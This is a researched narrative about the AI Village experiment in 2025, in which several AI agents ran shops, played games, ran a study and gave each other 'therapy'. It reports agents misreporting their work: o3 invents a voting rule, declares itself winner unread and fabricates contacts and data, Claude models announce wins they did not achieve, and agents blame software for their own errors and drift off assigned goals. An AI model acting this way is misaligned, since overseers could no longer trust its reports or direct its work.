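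The agents didn't take up everything their teammates offered, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro made artwork for the story that AI Digest considered far better than what the group used. It tried to post an image in the chat as encoded text, but the chat cut the text off. It then emailed another image to all the agents, who ignored it, and Gemini gave up. This suggests that agreeableness alone wasn't enough to get something into the group's shared memory.

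The other agents could also resist o3. At viewers' urging, they held a vote on whether it should remain leader. Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted for o3, Claude Opus 4 voted against, and Gemini was stuck in a computer session and didn't vote. o3 announced that under the stated rules a missing vote counted in favour of the current leader, though nobody had stated such a rule. The agents then surveyed the public, and o3 declared itself the winner without looking at the responses. Sonnet checked them and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3, which then gave up the position.

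Sonnet was able to disprove the survey claim by opening the results and counting. The claim about the list was much harder to disprove because a failed search could mean either that the file didn't exist or that somebody had misplaced it, and these agents were used to losing files on Google Drive. Sonnet's empty file probably made things worse, since anyone who searched for the list could find a document with the right name and the right number in it.

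The agents didn't believe the people who corrected them, and they had some reason for caution. Viewers had been trying to distract them or talk them out of their rules, and Claude Opus 4 kept a record in its memory of which visitors were helpful and which it shouldn't trust. Kozobarich describes a case in which agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated, then took the human correction for gaslighting. She gives no date, but the shorter search suggests this was a separate incident. She points out that the agents' logs proved they had searched for the document, but not that it had existed.

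Kozobarich argues more generally that agents start to treat agreement among themselves as evidence. She cites an experiment in which agents in group discussions were given persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts by other agents, and later adopted the false claims as memories. Something similar may well explain why the list persisted once all four agents had it in their notes. But the list began with one agent that invented things freely and gave most of the orders, and agreeableness doesn't explain either behaviour.

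Sage finally retired o3 for such disruption at the end of November 2025.

### The evening in Dolores Park

The organisers arranged for someone to livestream the event but told the agents to find their own host. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed to host. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already asked for a host on Twitter, where it had more than 400 followers. Larissa Schiavo saw the tweet on 17 June and volunteered. She worked with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or suffer.

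In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes working for the agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent everyone found most reliable, answered her within 15 minutes with the place, the time and an expected attendance of 20 to 25. It also promised a comprehensive guide for the host, with step-by-step instructions, but never delivered it, though this didn't lead to a four-day search as o3's contact list did. When Schiavo was slow to reply, the agents listed her in their notes as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and considered sending an urgent follow-up after 17 minutes.

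Schiavo received the slides at 6:08pm on the day of the event, less than an hour before the start, along with two posters and a QR code that didn't work. She began reading at 7:05pm. The audience voted at the first branching point, but the next slide made no sense. Schiavo reported this in the chat, and the agents edited the slides while everyone waited. AI Digest credits Claude Opus 4 with the fix, but Schiavo remembers Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the most helpful then. She writes that o3 kept insisting it could phone her, or come to the park and read the story itself.

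Afterwards the agents decided to thank her with food. They tried one delivery site after another to order a cheese pizza without a credit card, until a stranger from a running group, unprompted by the agents, offered the audience some spare cheese pizzas.

The audience was about a quarter of the size the agents had aimed for and unrepresentative of the public. Schiavo knew most of the people there, and many were interested in AI safety, though one person reported flying in from Austin, Texas. Binksmith observed that people at the event mainly saw the parts that had worked. They hadn't seen him end the venue search or viewers teach the agents to paste a link. The agents who organised another event in 2026 had no viewers in the chat to help them.

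## June to July 2025: competing shops, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's breakdown

On 26 June 2025, eight days after the reading in Dolores Park, Sage started a contest between the same four agents. Binksmith told Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to open a merchandise shop each, and said the shop with the most profit would win. The contest lasted until 15 July and took 31 running hours. Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, after insisting for two weeks that its computer was broken.

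The agents had no money, so they used print-on-demand services, mainly Printful. These companies make a shirt or sticker only after a customer orders it. The seller uploads a design, chooses the sizes and sets a price, and keeps what is left after the company takes its base cost.

Binksmith looked through the Printful accounts himself and announced the results on 16 July. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reproduces his message. The last column below gives the number of orders each agent thought it had, taken partly from that message and partly from AI Digest's machine-written summary, *Create your own merch store*.

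| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders | Orders by the agent's own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | 0 |

Opus made a profit of $126, and its three competitors made $129 between them. Tekofsky's figure of roughly $40 for the competitors is an average of three quite different results, and Sonnet made more than half as much as Opus. The $200 she reports as sales must also be a rounded profit, since the shops' total sales were $979 and their total profit was $255.

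Opus won on volume. It earned $5.25 per order and Sonnet earned $8.50.

### How the agents tried to sell

Part of the Claude models' head start came from asking for help. Both began by asking viewers in the chat to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and the viewers did. o3 tried a different platform, Redbubble, and got stuck on a CAPTCHA that repeatedly required it to find a toy aeroplane.

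Opus soon needed more help. Printful's button for creating a shop did nothing when Opus clicked it, and Opus spent over 75 minutes clicking again, searching the browser's developer console and trying other platforms. On 30 June a viewer called paleink pointed out that the shop's name was too long. The same day, Opus opened the shop and reported its first sale, an order of stickers.

Opus then found Telegraph, a publishing site that doesn't require email verification, and wrote more than 25 articles there to advertise its shop. One was titled "The Evening Rush Hour: Why 47% of Orders Happen 5:42-7:51 PM". Opus was miscounting its own orders, so the percentage can't have been based on good data. In other articles, it promised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. o3 went through Opus's checkout, found no discount and published a rebuttal on Telegraph. Opus then presented the rebuttal as part of the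 mystery. It isn't clear whether Opus made the discount up or misread a price. At a viewer's suggestion, Opus played a "dark overlord" in the chat for days, until Binksmith asked it to stop.

The articles' effect on sales is unclear. AI Digest credits them in its summary, but also mentions a surge of early customers. Opus couldn't have worked out which articles were effective, and o3 started building a tool to record where visitors came from only after the contest had ended.

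Claude 3.7 Sonnet sold T-shirts for $14.99, some with Japanese themes. It emailed influencers, but the emails bounced because it had sent them to "influencer.jp", which isn't a real domain. It had made the same mistake during the charity fundraiser, when it thanked a donor at an address it had invented. It also thought it was running a Google advertising campaign that had never started. Unlike the other agents, though, it knew how many orders it had.

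o3 had no shop until about Day 98, a week before the end. Reddit's automatic moderation removed all its posts, and the forum Hacker News locked it out. It offered two products and wrote three Telegraph articles. On the last day it tried to buy something from its own shop so as to have at least one sale, and ran out of time while entering the payment details. It already had eight orders.

There were eight orders in about a week, with hardly any successful advertising, so most customers probably already followed the Village. Tekofsky also reports that viewers were often the agents' customers. If so, the contest partly measured how well viewers knew and liked each agent, and Opus had made itself the most visible of the four. Its lead over Sonnet is therefore weak evidence that the newer Claude model was better at business. The 25 articles are better evidence of a difference, because they show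 that Opus kept working on the assigned goal for weeks.

None of the agents adapted easily to competing. They shared folders and wrote troubleshooting guides for each other, and on Day 93 the organisers had to clarify that each agent was on its own. In the Thing of Things interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky recalls that o3 decided to help the others while it had no shop. Its help was so ineffective that it would have worked well as sabotage, though she thinks o3 was probably sincere.

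### False market tips and shirts in one size

On the second day, before the organisers closed the chat to them, viewers began posting invented market news. They wrote that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, that a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears by 35%, and that goldfish had risen 9,872%. One viewer claimed that the EU had banned squirrel merchandise because of an eavesdropping scandal.

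The agents took the tips seriously. Claude 3.7 Sonnet designed a shirt for an "AI Village Squirrel Squad". Gemini dropped its own idea, a neural network blooming like a flower, and drew a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. According to the editor's notes in AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, which Gemini wrote and the organisers corrected, only Gemini went on to sell something based on the tips, so Sonnet probably never put its squirrel shirt on sale. The bear may have been a reasonable choice, because if viewers were the customers, the people who had invented the demand were also the most likely to buy the shirt.

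The agents learned about a more expensive mistake only after the contest. Binksmith reopened the chat on 16 July, and viewers told the agents that most of their T-shirts came in a single size. One viewer, RadicalWasp, had bought a shirt in XS, the only size the shop offered, and it didn't fit. Printful requires the seller to click a button for every size, and the agents hadn't noticed. Opus announced that it had fixed its shirt, then found that the shirt was available only in 5XL. Another viewer had to coach it patiently until its sizes and prices were right.

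The missing sizes affected the winner as much as the losers, and nobody knows how many customers left because they couldn't find their size. All four agents readily blamed the software, reporting the missing sizes as Printful bugs. o3 spent hours looking for a button to export its sales data and concluded that Printful had no such feature, though a viewer insisted that the button was there. Gemini was therefore not the only agent that habitually mistook its own errors for bugs, but it kept doing so for longer and wrote about it differently.

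### From misclicks to a plea for help

Gemini's trouble began before the contest. AI Digest's *Holiday* page for the preceding week describes clicks that didn't register and a frozen terminal from Day 83. When Gemini couldn't get into its Google account, it asked Google for help on Twitter and included its password in the tweet to prove the account was its own. Twitter suspended Gemini. Gemini then downloaded Firefox's source code, searched it for the cause and switched off a graphics setting, and the browser worked again on Day 85, the day before the contest began. The page is machine-written, and Gemini may have misdiagnosed the fault. But it had spent three days treating its computer as defective, and the approach had apparently worked.

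During the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one fault after another. It said that Firefox's password manager was blocking Printful's sign-up form, and then that a "Publish" button didn't work. On Day 91, the drawing program XPaint opened whenever Gemini tried to continue. On Day 98, Gemini couldn't reach the folder with its designs, and a day later it reported that the terminal, the browser and Gmail had failed as well.

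The organisers, who could see the screenshots, found that most of these bugs were Gemini's own mistakes. It clicked in the wrong place or filled in forms incorrectly, then blamed the system. In April, GPT-4o had kept opening XPaint by accident on a different machine, which also suggests inaccurate clicking. The scaffold's terminal did have a fault at one point, though, so Gemini wasn't wrong every time.

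On 9 July, Day 99, Gemini published an article on Telegraph titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". It called the text "a message in a bottle" and wrote that its virtual machine was in "advanced, cascading failure". It also claimed that it couldn't contact the administrators, but it had emailed the help desk earlier and ignored the reply. Its browser also still worked well enough for it to type and click, which it had to do to publish the article.

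In *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*, Carrigan wonders whether this was the first well-documented case of a language model posting a public message of its own accord. "Of its own accord" may be too strong, since Opus was already using Telegraph to advertise its shop and Gemini could have picked up the idea from the chat. Carrigan also warns against reading the plea as an accurate account of the failure or as an expression of inner desperation. Similarly, words such as "despair" and "breakdown" describe only the text Gemini produced, since nobody has shown that the model felt anything.

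Zak and Larissa stepped in the next day. Zak found that Gemini was misusing its function for looking up a button's coordinates, so it kept clicking the wrong things. They restarted its computer and, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, talked with the agent until its messages improved. Tekofsky calls this possibly the first mental health intervention for an AI, though much of it was ordinary technical support.

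Gemini had less help before that than Opus did. Opus had made a similar mistake about its shop's name, but corrected it after a single remark from a viewer. Most of Gemini's decline came after the organisers had closed the chat, when viewers could no longer explain errors as they happened. The ignored email suggests that advice wouldn't always have worked, but the two agents differed less than their results imply.

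### Gemini did sell shirts

Gemini did list a product, contrary to AI Digest's summary of the contest. Binksmith found four orders and $106 of revenue in Gemini's Printful account. According to the organisers' notes, Gemini opened the shop 13 days before the contest ended and uploaded the shirt five days before the end. Counting back from 15 July, the upload was on about 10 July, the day of the intervention.

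The summary's other figures help explain the error. It lists 40 orders for Opus and none for o3, which matches what those agents believed but not Printful's records. The models that write AI Digest's summaries can't see the computer sessions, so this summary repeated what the agents claimed in the chat, and three of the four agents were wrong.

Gemini's account isn't reliable either. Gemini acknowledged the four sales and wrote that they were a surprise because it had thought the shop was deserted. But it also wrote that it had rushed to list the shirt with only a day left and had finally settled on Redbubble. The organisers corrected the timing, and as far as they know the Redbubble shop never worked.

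### How the memory kept the belief going

Tekofsky suspects that Gemini's memory made matters worse. Gemini had recorded one interface error after another, so it came to expect that the next misclick would be a system bug too.

The way the Village worked in mid-2025 could reinforce Gemini's mistakes. If Gemini clicked beside a button and nothing happened, it would conclude that the button was broken and write this down at the end of the session. The scaffold then put the note at the start of every later prompt. The next time a click failed, the prompt already contained a history of broken buttons, so another broken button looked like the obvious explanation, and Gemini would write that down too. Clicks that worked probably left no comparable trace, because an agent had little reason to note them.

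o3's contact list had lasted for a similar reason, but it began with people who didn't exist. Gemini's notes began with things that had really happened. The clicks had failed, and only the explanation was wrong. This made the mistake harder to correct, because each new failure seemed to confirm it. Gemini could have tested the explanation by checking where the pointer had landed.

Learning the real cause from Zak didn't help Gemini for long. A week later, on 17 July, it emailed the help desk again about "critical" issues. The viewer paleink found that the "Continue" button wasn't working because Gemini was trying to price a shirt below Printful's base cost. In its later account, Gemini repeats Zak's explanation and calls the experience humbling, but it still describes the unresponsive "Publish" button as a bug and ends by suggesting that it donate its $22 to a project for browser stability.

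The belief also spread. Tekofsky reports that Gemini's claims led other agents to doubt their own computers.

### What the word counts can show

The one measurement of Gemini's language during these weeks comes from Tekofsky's statistical post of autumn 2025. She scored the agents' chat messages with VADER, a list of words with positive and negative values, and Gemini's negative score peaked around 15 July. She links the peak to the end of the contest and to the plea.

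The dates fit the first of these better. The plea appeared on 9 July, the intervention followed on 10 July, and the peak came about five days later, when Gemini was supposedly back at work. The plea was on Telegraph, so a count of chat messages would not have included it.

Counting words from a list also can't reliably separate distress from subject matter. A dry report that an upload failed because of an error contains several negative words, and Gemini wrote many such reports. The peak is good evidence that its vocabulary became more negative in mid-July, but it can't show whether that came from pleading or bug reports.

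Over the whole 24 weeks, Gemini's negative score was barely higher than o3's and lower than that of Claude Opus 4.1, which published no pleas for help. All the agents scored below 6%. One bad fortnight can have little effect on an average over months, so this doesn't contradict the peak, but nobody could have told from Gemini's overall score that it was the agent that had a breakdown.

### The model or its memory?

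The Village had only one Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one memory, so watching it for longer couldn't show how much of its behaviour in July came from the model and how much from the memory. Tekofsky raises this problem when she asks whether a fresh instance would have developed the same pattern.

Sage could test whether the breakdown came from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself or from the notes it had accumulated. It could give several instances of the model an empty memory and a shop to build, then count how many end up reporting that they are trapped. It could also give Gemini's notes from early July to a Claude model. If Claude then started to see bugs everywhere, the notes would explain much of the behaviour. Sage does run side villages with fresh memories, but neither of the two that Tekofsky describes in an interview with Thing of Things tested this. In one the models had to open a Twitter account, and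 in the other they had to surprise each other. Even without such a test, Tekofsky says in the interview that Gemini 2.5 "getting sad" seems a relatively stable trait, because other people keep running into it.

Evidence from outside the Village supports her on the tone. The Deccan Herald reported on a user who watched Gemini write increasingly disturbing messages about itself as it failed to debug some code. One user's story is weak evidence, but *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) tested the tendency more systematically, in many separate conversations where the user kept rejecting the model's answers. The effect was largest in Gemma, Google's family of openly available models. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with the 27-billion-parameter version contained strongly negative emotional language, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller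 relative of the Village's model, also spiralled into self-deprecation, though neither it nor Gemini Pro became incoherent as Gemma sometimes did.

These conversations started without weeks of notes about broken buttons, so memory in the Village's sense can't have caused the language. But accumulated text still mattered. The Gemma model's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth as rejections piled up. The Village's scaffold can keep a record of failures in the model's context for months, long after an ordinary chat would have ended.

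Gemini models therefore probably tend to write in despairing terms after repeated failure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory probably kept bringing the failures back up. It is less certain that these causes explain its belief in bugs, because the 2026 experiments didn't test that belief and the other agents partly shared it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's relapse in 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because it was the same instance and still had its memory.

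## July to November 2025: GPT-5 joins, and work stalls on spreadsheets and supposed bugs

On 17 July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro again emailed the help desk about its computer. The next day, Sage gave the four agents a new goal, which was to design a benchmark for pursuing open-ended goals and then test themselves on it. The goal lasted until 12 August and took 79 running hours, or about three hours every day.

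AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* describes how o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote nearly the same framework and named it AIVOP. The agents then spent ten days on task descriptions and scoring rules. On 28 July, Binksmith told them that they had "almost entirely spent time writing and editing Google Docs" and that he would love to see them doing things. Opus 4 responded by building small web applications, about one every 25 minutes, though it later claimed to have finished far more tests than it had. Gemini tried to make a documentary and went through five video programs.

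o3 gave itself a different job. It recorded in its memory that it was "Custodian" of the "Master Benchmark Scoresheet", and Tekofsky reports that it logged everyone's progress instead of doing the tasks.

### What o3 was looking for

On 30 July, Day 120, o3 wanted to update row A-009 of the scoresheet and found that the row had disappeared. Google Sheets keeps dated copies of a spreadsheet, so o3 decided to restore the row from the 27 July copy.

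The plan was sensible, but o3 couldn't work the panel. It had to scroll past all the later automatic saves to reach 27 July, and the scrollbar jumped back after each drag. o3 tried collapsing each day's saves into one line, pressing Page Down and dragging the bar further, and it repeatedly opened the calculator by accident. On 12 August, the last day of the goal, it was still a day or two short of the version it wanted. Refilling the row from scratch would almost certainly have been quicker.

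AI Digest's machine-written profile of o3 calls this "The Great Version History Scroll of Days 132-143" and says o3 was trying to find a document from 15 August. That can't be right, because Day 132 was 11 August. The profile seems to have merged the search for A-009 with another that began a week later.

o3's search for a spreadsheet grew out of the short holiday between goals, when some agents couldn't type in an online form they had made. According to AI Digest, o3 drew up an "environment matrix" on 15 August to record which agent used which browser. The next goal, to complete as many games as possible in a week, began on 18 August. Within 35 minutes of the announcement, o3 was looking for a spreadsheet called "Environment Matrix – Forms Freeze 2025-08-15" to change who could open it. It scrolled through its Firefox history for five days. In AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can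 in a week!* (2025), o3 repeatedly reports that the sheet must be within the next screen or two.

Sage had tried to prevent this with an opening message from Binksmith, which said that the holiday project was over and asked the agents to update their memories. Binksmith recounts in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that the organisers noticed on the first day that o3 was off topic and told it to follow the goal. o3 played the number puzzle 2048 for one session and said it would continue, but then went back to spreadsheets for the rest of the week.

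Binksmith thinks this was partly due to o3's memory. o3 added the new goal to its notes but didn't delete the old tasks, so it later treated them as current. That explains how it could drift back to them after a direct instruction. But Opus 4, Sonnet and Gemini had worked on the same holiday project, and all of them played games that week, so something specific to o3 also seems necessary. Binksmith also says that o3 "seems to really love spreadsheets", but this is more of a description than a cause. o3's reports that it was nearly finished probably also gave it a reason to continue.

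The following week the agents could do whatever they liked, so the search no longer displaced an assigned goal. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that o3 queried Firefox's history database, which was much faster than scrolling, and then asked the help desk to recover the file. On 28 August the staff replied that the file had "never existed". o3 then created "Environment Matrix – Reconstructed 2025-08-28" and asked the others to help fill it in from memory.

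o3 may not have imagined the whole thing. Binksmith concludes that the spreadsheet probably didn't exist because five days of searching hadn't turned it up, but o3 searched so badly that this is weak evidence. The date and the words "Forms Freeze" match a problem the agents had on 15 August. o3 may have written the matrix in a report or a chat message and later misremembered it as a spreadsheet. Either way, it spent most of two weeks trying to fix the sharing settings of a table that nobody else still needed.

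### The gaming week

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 joined on the day the gaming goal began, which brought the roster to seven. Binksmith advised them to avoid games that needed quick reactions, since an agent can act only every few seconds. By his count they won no games.

| Agent | What it mostly did | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2048 | 3,036 points; one of the six word puzzles in the game Hurdle |
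| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2048 | 3,076 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tried more than 19 games | The rank of "veteran footman" in Progress Knight |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Mahjong Solitaire and Sudoku | Finished nothing |
| GPT-5 | Minesweeper | Never came close to winning |
| Grok 4 | Chess, then Minesweeper | Finished nothing |
| o3 | Spreadsheets | One session of 2048 |

Binksmith named Opus 4 the best player, mainly for the word puzzle. The machine-written summary on AI Digest instead lists Opus 4.1 as the likely winner, with two completed games. Opus 4.1 had announced a win at Mahjong, but the screenshots showed that it had never matched a pair of tiles. Opus 4 also announced a win at Minesweeper when it had flagged only four of the ten mines.

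The three newest agents did worse than the three older ones that played. They had only just arrived, and one week is a short trial, but their results don't suggest that a later release date helped. The choice of game mattered more. In 2048 the player slides numbered tiles in one of four directions, and even random moves get quite far. Minesweeper requires reading the board exactly, and the summaries of GPT-5's reasoning suggest that it wasn't seeing the board accurately. It kept changing the zoom level, but this didn't help, and its moves were about as good as random ones.

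GPT-5 picked Minesweeper within a minute and stayed with it all week. AI Digest's profile describes two weeks of "logic-only" play, which ended when part of the browser window covered the bottom row. Binksmith's account confirms only the first of those weeks. GPT-5 also spent one and a half of the week's five days on a scoresheet for the contest. It wrote the column headings, entered little useful data, and struggled to share the document with the others, as GPT-4o and o1 had in the spring.

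*GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, argues that GPT-5 could hardly help misreading the Minesweeper board, but could have noticed that it kept losing and chosen another game. The essay also suggests, from the hours GPT-5 spent on sharing the scoresheet, that its training had taught it little about setting priorities. That seems a fair reading of the week. Gemini changed games constantly and found one that suited it, Progress Knight, which largely plays itself while the player waits. This was mostly luck, since Gemini gave up on many games because it mistook its own misclicks for bugs.

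Sage later repeated the gaming goal without letting the agents share information in the group chat. Tekofsky reports that these agents kept playing whichever game they picked first. In the original week, agents announced which games were going well, and others copied them and scored more than they would have alone. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried and abandoned chess, Solitaire, Sudoku and Minesweeper before it followed Opus 4 to 2048, where it did slightly better than Opus 4.

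Tekofsky doesn't say how many repeat runs there were or what the scores were, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The chat also didn't help every agent. Grok 4 copied GPT-5's choice of Minesweeper, and GPT-5 ignored the better examples available to it. Still, the comparison means that Sonnet's score doesn't measure what Sonnet would have managed alone.

### Bugs that nobody could reproduce

By late August, the agents were joining each other in blaming the software. In the free week, Gemini wrote reports on the "State of the Platform", and Opus 4.1 declared that one Sudoku site had a "100% failure rate" after it found 13 puzzles in a row impossible to solve. Opus 4.1 had made many logical errors in Sudoku the week before, so its own mistakes had probably made these puzzles impossible. On the last day, the agents spent an hour sharing two screenshots. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could open them,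 and the group called this "undeniable evidence" that the platform was failing.

Sage had already told Gemini to assume by default that it had made a mistake, and Gemini performed better while the instruction stayed at the top of its memory. As Gemini repeatedly rewrote its memory, the instruction lost its meaning and the old habit returned. This supports the suspicion that Gemini's notes had prolonged its trouble in July, because changing the notes changed its behaviour.

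The next goal, from 1 to 5 September, was a debating tournament. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* counts ten debates, of which the opposing side won seven. Agents often forfeited speeches because they were busy preparing documents when their turn came. Tekofsky names o3 as the winner and thinks this was one of only two goals in 2025 that a non-Anthropic model clearly won. Debating may have suited o3 because it took place in the chat and needed no mouse.

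On the third day Binksmith reminded the agents that nearly all their previous bugs had been their own errors. They spent most of the last two days documenting bugs anyway. (An outsider sent them an email in Russian telling them to start debating. They checked with Binksmith, judged it suspicious and refused.)

During this work Opus 4.1 reported that the agents could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they tested, and it conceded that this supported Binksmith. The figure probably understates the problem, because it covers only the bugs the agents chose to test, and they were checking their own reports. An agent that clicked in the wrong place twice would have confirmed a bug that didn't exist, so some of the other 52% may not have been real either.

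A few faults did have a cause other than a misplaced click. o3's list eventually reached B-026, for Google Drive links that worked at first and later led to an error page. Because of this fault, the agents made six versions of one document. In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky says the most likely explanation is that agents cut short or garbled the links when they condensed their memories. A Drive link contains a long string of arbitrary characters, and one wrong character breaks it. o3 concluded that links stopped working after the sixth use, but Tekofsky suspects that it made up the count.

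The links really were broken, but Google was not at fault. More accurate clicking wouldn't have fixed them, and a newer model that rewrote its notes under the same scaffold could have had the same problem.

### An experiment without conditions

From 8 to 19 September the agents had to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. Claude Opus 4 left on the first day, so six agents took part. They decided to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI.

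GPT-5 summarised the others' ideas and proposed a plan, which Opus 4.1 expanded. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes a design that varied three features of the recommendation, two with three settings and one with two. That gives 18 conditions, and five scenarios for each make 90 versions. The agents calculated that they needed 126 participants, or seven per condition.

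The agents had no money to pay anyone and couldn't run sessions in person because they had no bodies, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet soon offered time slots in rooms that didn't exist. The organisers stepped in because the agents were about to promise people payment, confidentiality and an ethics review. On 11 September Zak, of Sage, also told them to stop documenting bugs and start running the experiment. The agents moved to a simple online survey, which Opus 4.1 wrote. The free survey account allowed only ten responses, so Sage paid for a better one, but first there was some confusion because o3 insisted that the account was its own.

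Recruitment was difficult for reasons that had little to do with the models' ability. Reddit's network security blocked them, Discord required them to solve CAPTCHAs, and Twitter had suspended some of their accounts. Sonnet sent many emails, mostly to addresses it had invented, and then posted on Twitter. The methods the staff had suggested worked best. 39 people responded, 31% of the planned number, and most were male graduates aged 25 to 34.

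On the last day, Opus 4.1 exported the data and found that it contained no conditions. The survey had asked for the last digit of each person's birth year so that the agents could randomly assign people to conditions, but nobody had built that step. Everyone had answered the same questions, so there were no groups to compare.

The study would have failed even with that step in place. A single digit has only ten values, so it can't by itself select one of 18 conditions, and 39 people would have left about two in each. The agents could describe a good experiment and run a survey, but after they simplified the plan, the survey no longer carried out the experiment. Tekofsky points out that students make similar mistakes in their first experiments.

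Opus 4.1 and Sonnet did nearly all of the work, and Gemini tested the survey and wrote a final report that criticised every error. Grok 4 was supposed to plan the material that participants would see, but it got nowhere and by the eighth day was playing a game. o3 spent almost the whole time on a bug list it had started under Gemini's influence, and GPT-5 spent almost the whole time helping it. GPT-5 also made its own survey but never showed it to anyone. Tekofsky thought this survey was more sensible than the one the group used, although it promised payment and an ethics board.

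### Therapy week

AI Digest's *Take a bunch of personality tests!* describes a week of tests that began with yet another warning about supposed bugs. Sage then asked the agents to work on their bad habits by giving each other therapy from 29 September to 3 October.

o3 proposed that each agent name a recurring problem, a strength, and a "nudge", meaning a sentence that the others could send when the problem came up. Its diagnosis of itself was accurate. It wrote that it blamed outside bugs "instead of questioning whether my approach is flawed", and asked the others to check whether anyone else could reproduce what it saw. Grok 4 said that it kept repeating failed workarounds. Sonnet said that it put harmony ahead of solving problems, which fits its part in the search for o3's contact list in June.

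AI Digest's *Give each other therapy* records that the first real test of the agents' therapy came within an hour and a half. Grok 4 kept pressing Enter, more than 20 times in all, with no effect. Opus 4.1 told it to click the "Go" button instead and gave the coordinates. Grok eventually stopped and called its behaviour "a classic persistence loop", but it fell into the same pattern dozens more times that week.

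The following day Gemini posted the same message 11 times in 17 minutes, saying it was waiting for GPT-5. Opus 4.1 asked, "What simple, immediate action could you take instead of waiting?" Gemini stopped. By the end of the week it had gone more than 175 minutes without posting, almost a whole day in the Village, which then ran for 180 minutes a day. AI Digest presents this as the therapy's greatest success. It meant fewer repeated messages in the chat, but it doesn't show that Gemini got more done.

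The agents also agreed on a "2-action rule" to try something else if the same action failed twice with the same result, but they didn't follow it for long. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had joined on the second day, spent over 140 minutes trying to type into one document before it discovered that typing worked in a new one. GPT-5 spent all five days trying to complete a personality test and capture its results, though personality tests had been the previous week's goal.

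The nudges worked when another agent was watching and had something specific to suggest. They helped much less when an agent was working alone, since it had to recognise its own loop before it could apply the rule. The evidence comes from a machine-written account, with no tally of successes and failures and no comparable week without therapy.

Binksmith evidently wasn't convinced that the problem had gone. On 6 October he let the agents choose their own goals but ruled out documents, spreadsheets and bug reports. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) shows that this only partly worked. o3 stopped keeping a bug list and began a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, but the program was still failing at the eighth run because of indentation errors in its YAML configuration file. Opus 4.1 wrote a policy framework and a long retrospective, so OpenAI's models weren't the only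 ones that tended to produce documents.

### Would GPT-5 have cured the habit?

Sage had replaced o1 with o3, but it kept o3 when it added GPT-5 in August. The two models, both from the same company, then worked on the same goals for more than three months. Comparing them over that period gives a better idea of what a replacement would have changed than a before-and-after comparison would.

It probably wouldn't have ended the habit, since GPT-5 arrived without months of notes about spreadsheets and still spent 30% of its first week on one. Tekofsky describes both agents as notorious for neglecting assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks. In October, when Binksmith had forbidden spreadsheets, GPT-5 archived research papers and recorded a SHA-256 fingerprint for each. o3 attached the same kind of fingerprint to its evidence that month. GPT-5 was still certifying files this way in late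 2026, long after o3 had gone.

o3 was worse than GPT-5, though. GPT-5's scoresheet was at least about the contest, and it spent the rest of that week playing, while o3's spreadsheet belonged to a finished project. GPT-5 later neglected the study partly because it was helping with o3's bug list. Without o3, GPT-5 might have found something more useful to do, or started a list of its own.

o3 and GPT-5 differed more clearly in how they affected other agents. Over 2025, AI Digest counted 13.9 chat messages an hour from o3 and 8.1 from GPT-5. o3 made 0.3 more requests an hour than it received, while GPT-5 made about as many as it received. As far as Tekofsky could tell, GPT-5 was also truthful during the gaming week. A quiet agent working on a pointless spreadsheet mostly wastes its own time, whereas o3 had wasted days of the whole group's work in June.

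### Why Grok 4 and o3 left

The organisers retired Grok 4 on 29 October because it couldn't use the scaffold. Grok often formatted its instructions wrongly, so the Village's server rejected even simple keystrokes. Some of those attempts to press Enter during therapy week may have failed for this reason. Binksmith notes that people elsewhere also reported Grok 4 inventing its own format for such instructions. On its first day in the Village, Grok sent more than 40 messages in under 20 seconds, mostly variations on "Stopping" and "Done". In mid-October, when each agent had to build a personal website, Sonnet had to make Grok's.

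Grok 4 could still act to some extent. AI Digest's *Grok 4* page lists 13,764 computer actions in 166 active hours, or 83 an hour, compared with 130 for o3, though the count may include failed attempts. Grok 4 might have behaved differently with a scaffold that accepted its format, so its record is poor evidence of how well it could reason or plan.

When Grok left, the group was near the end of a two-week project to reduce global poverty. The agents had built a tool that checks which benefits a person can claim, and had emailed charities about it. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), they spent the last day trying and failing to fix a two-space indentation error in a YAML file on the code-hosting site GitHub. o3, whose profile describes it as the agent "keeping the lights on", was good at this kind of work and had built much of the project's infrastructure,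 including data checks and test scripts.

Tekofsky says Sage removed o3 because it had spread hallucinated information for months and derailed the other agents, not because of its spreadsheets. It hadn't stopped by November. While she was writing about its habit of inventing placeholder data, o3 failed to find some figures and created "synthetic" ones.

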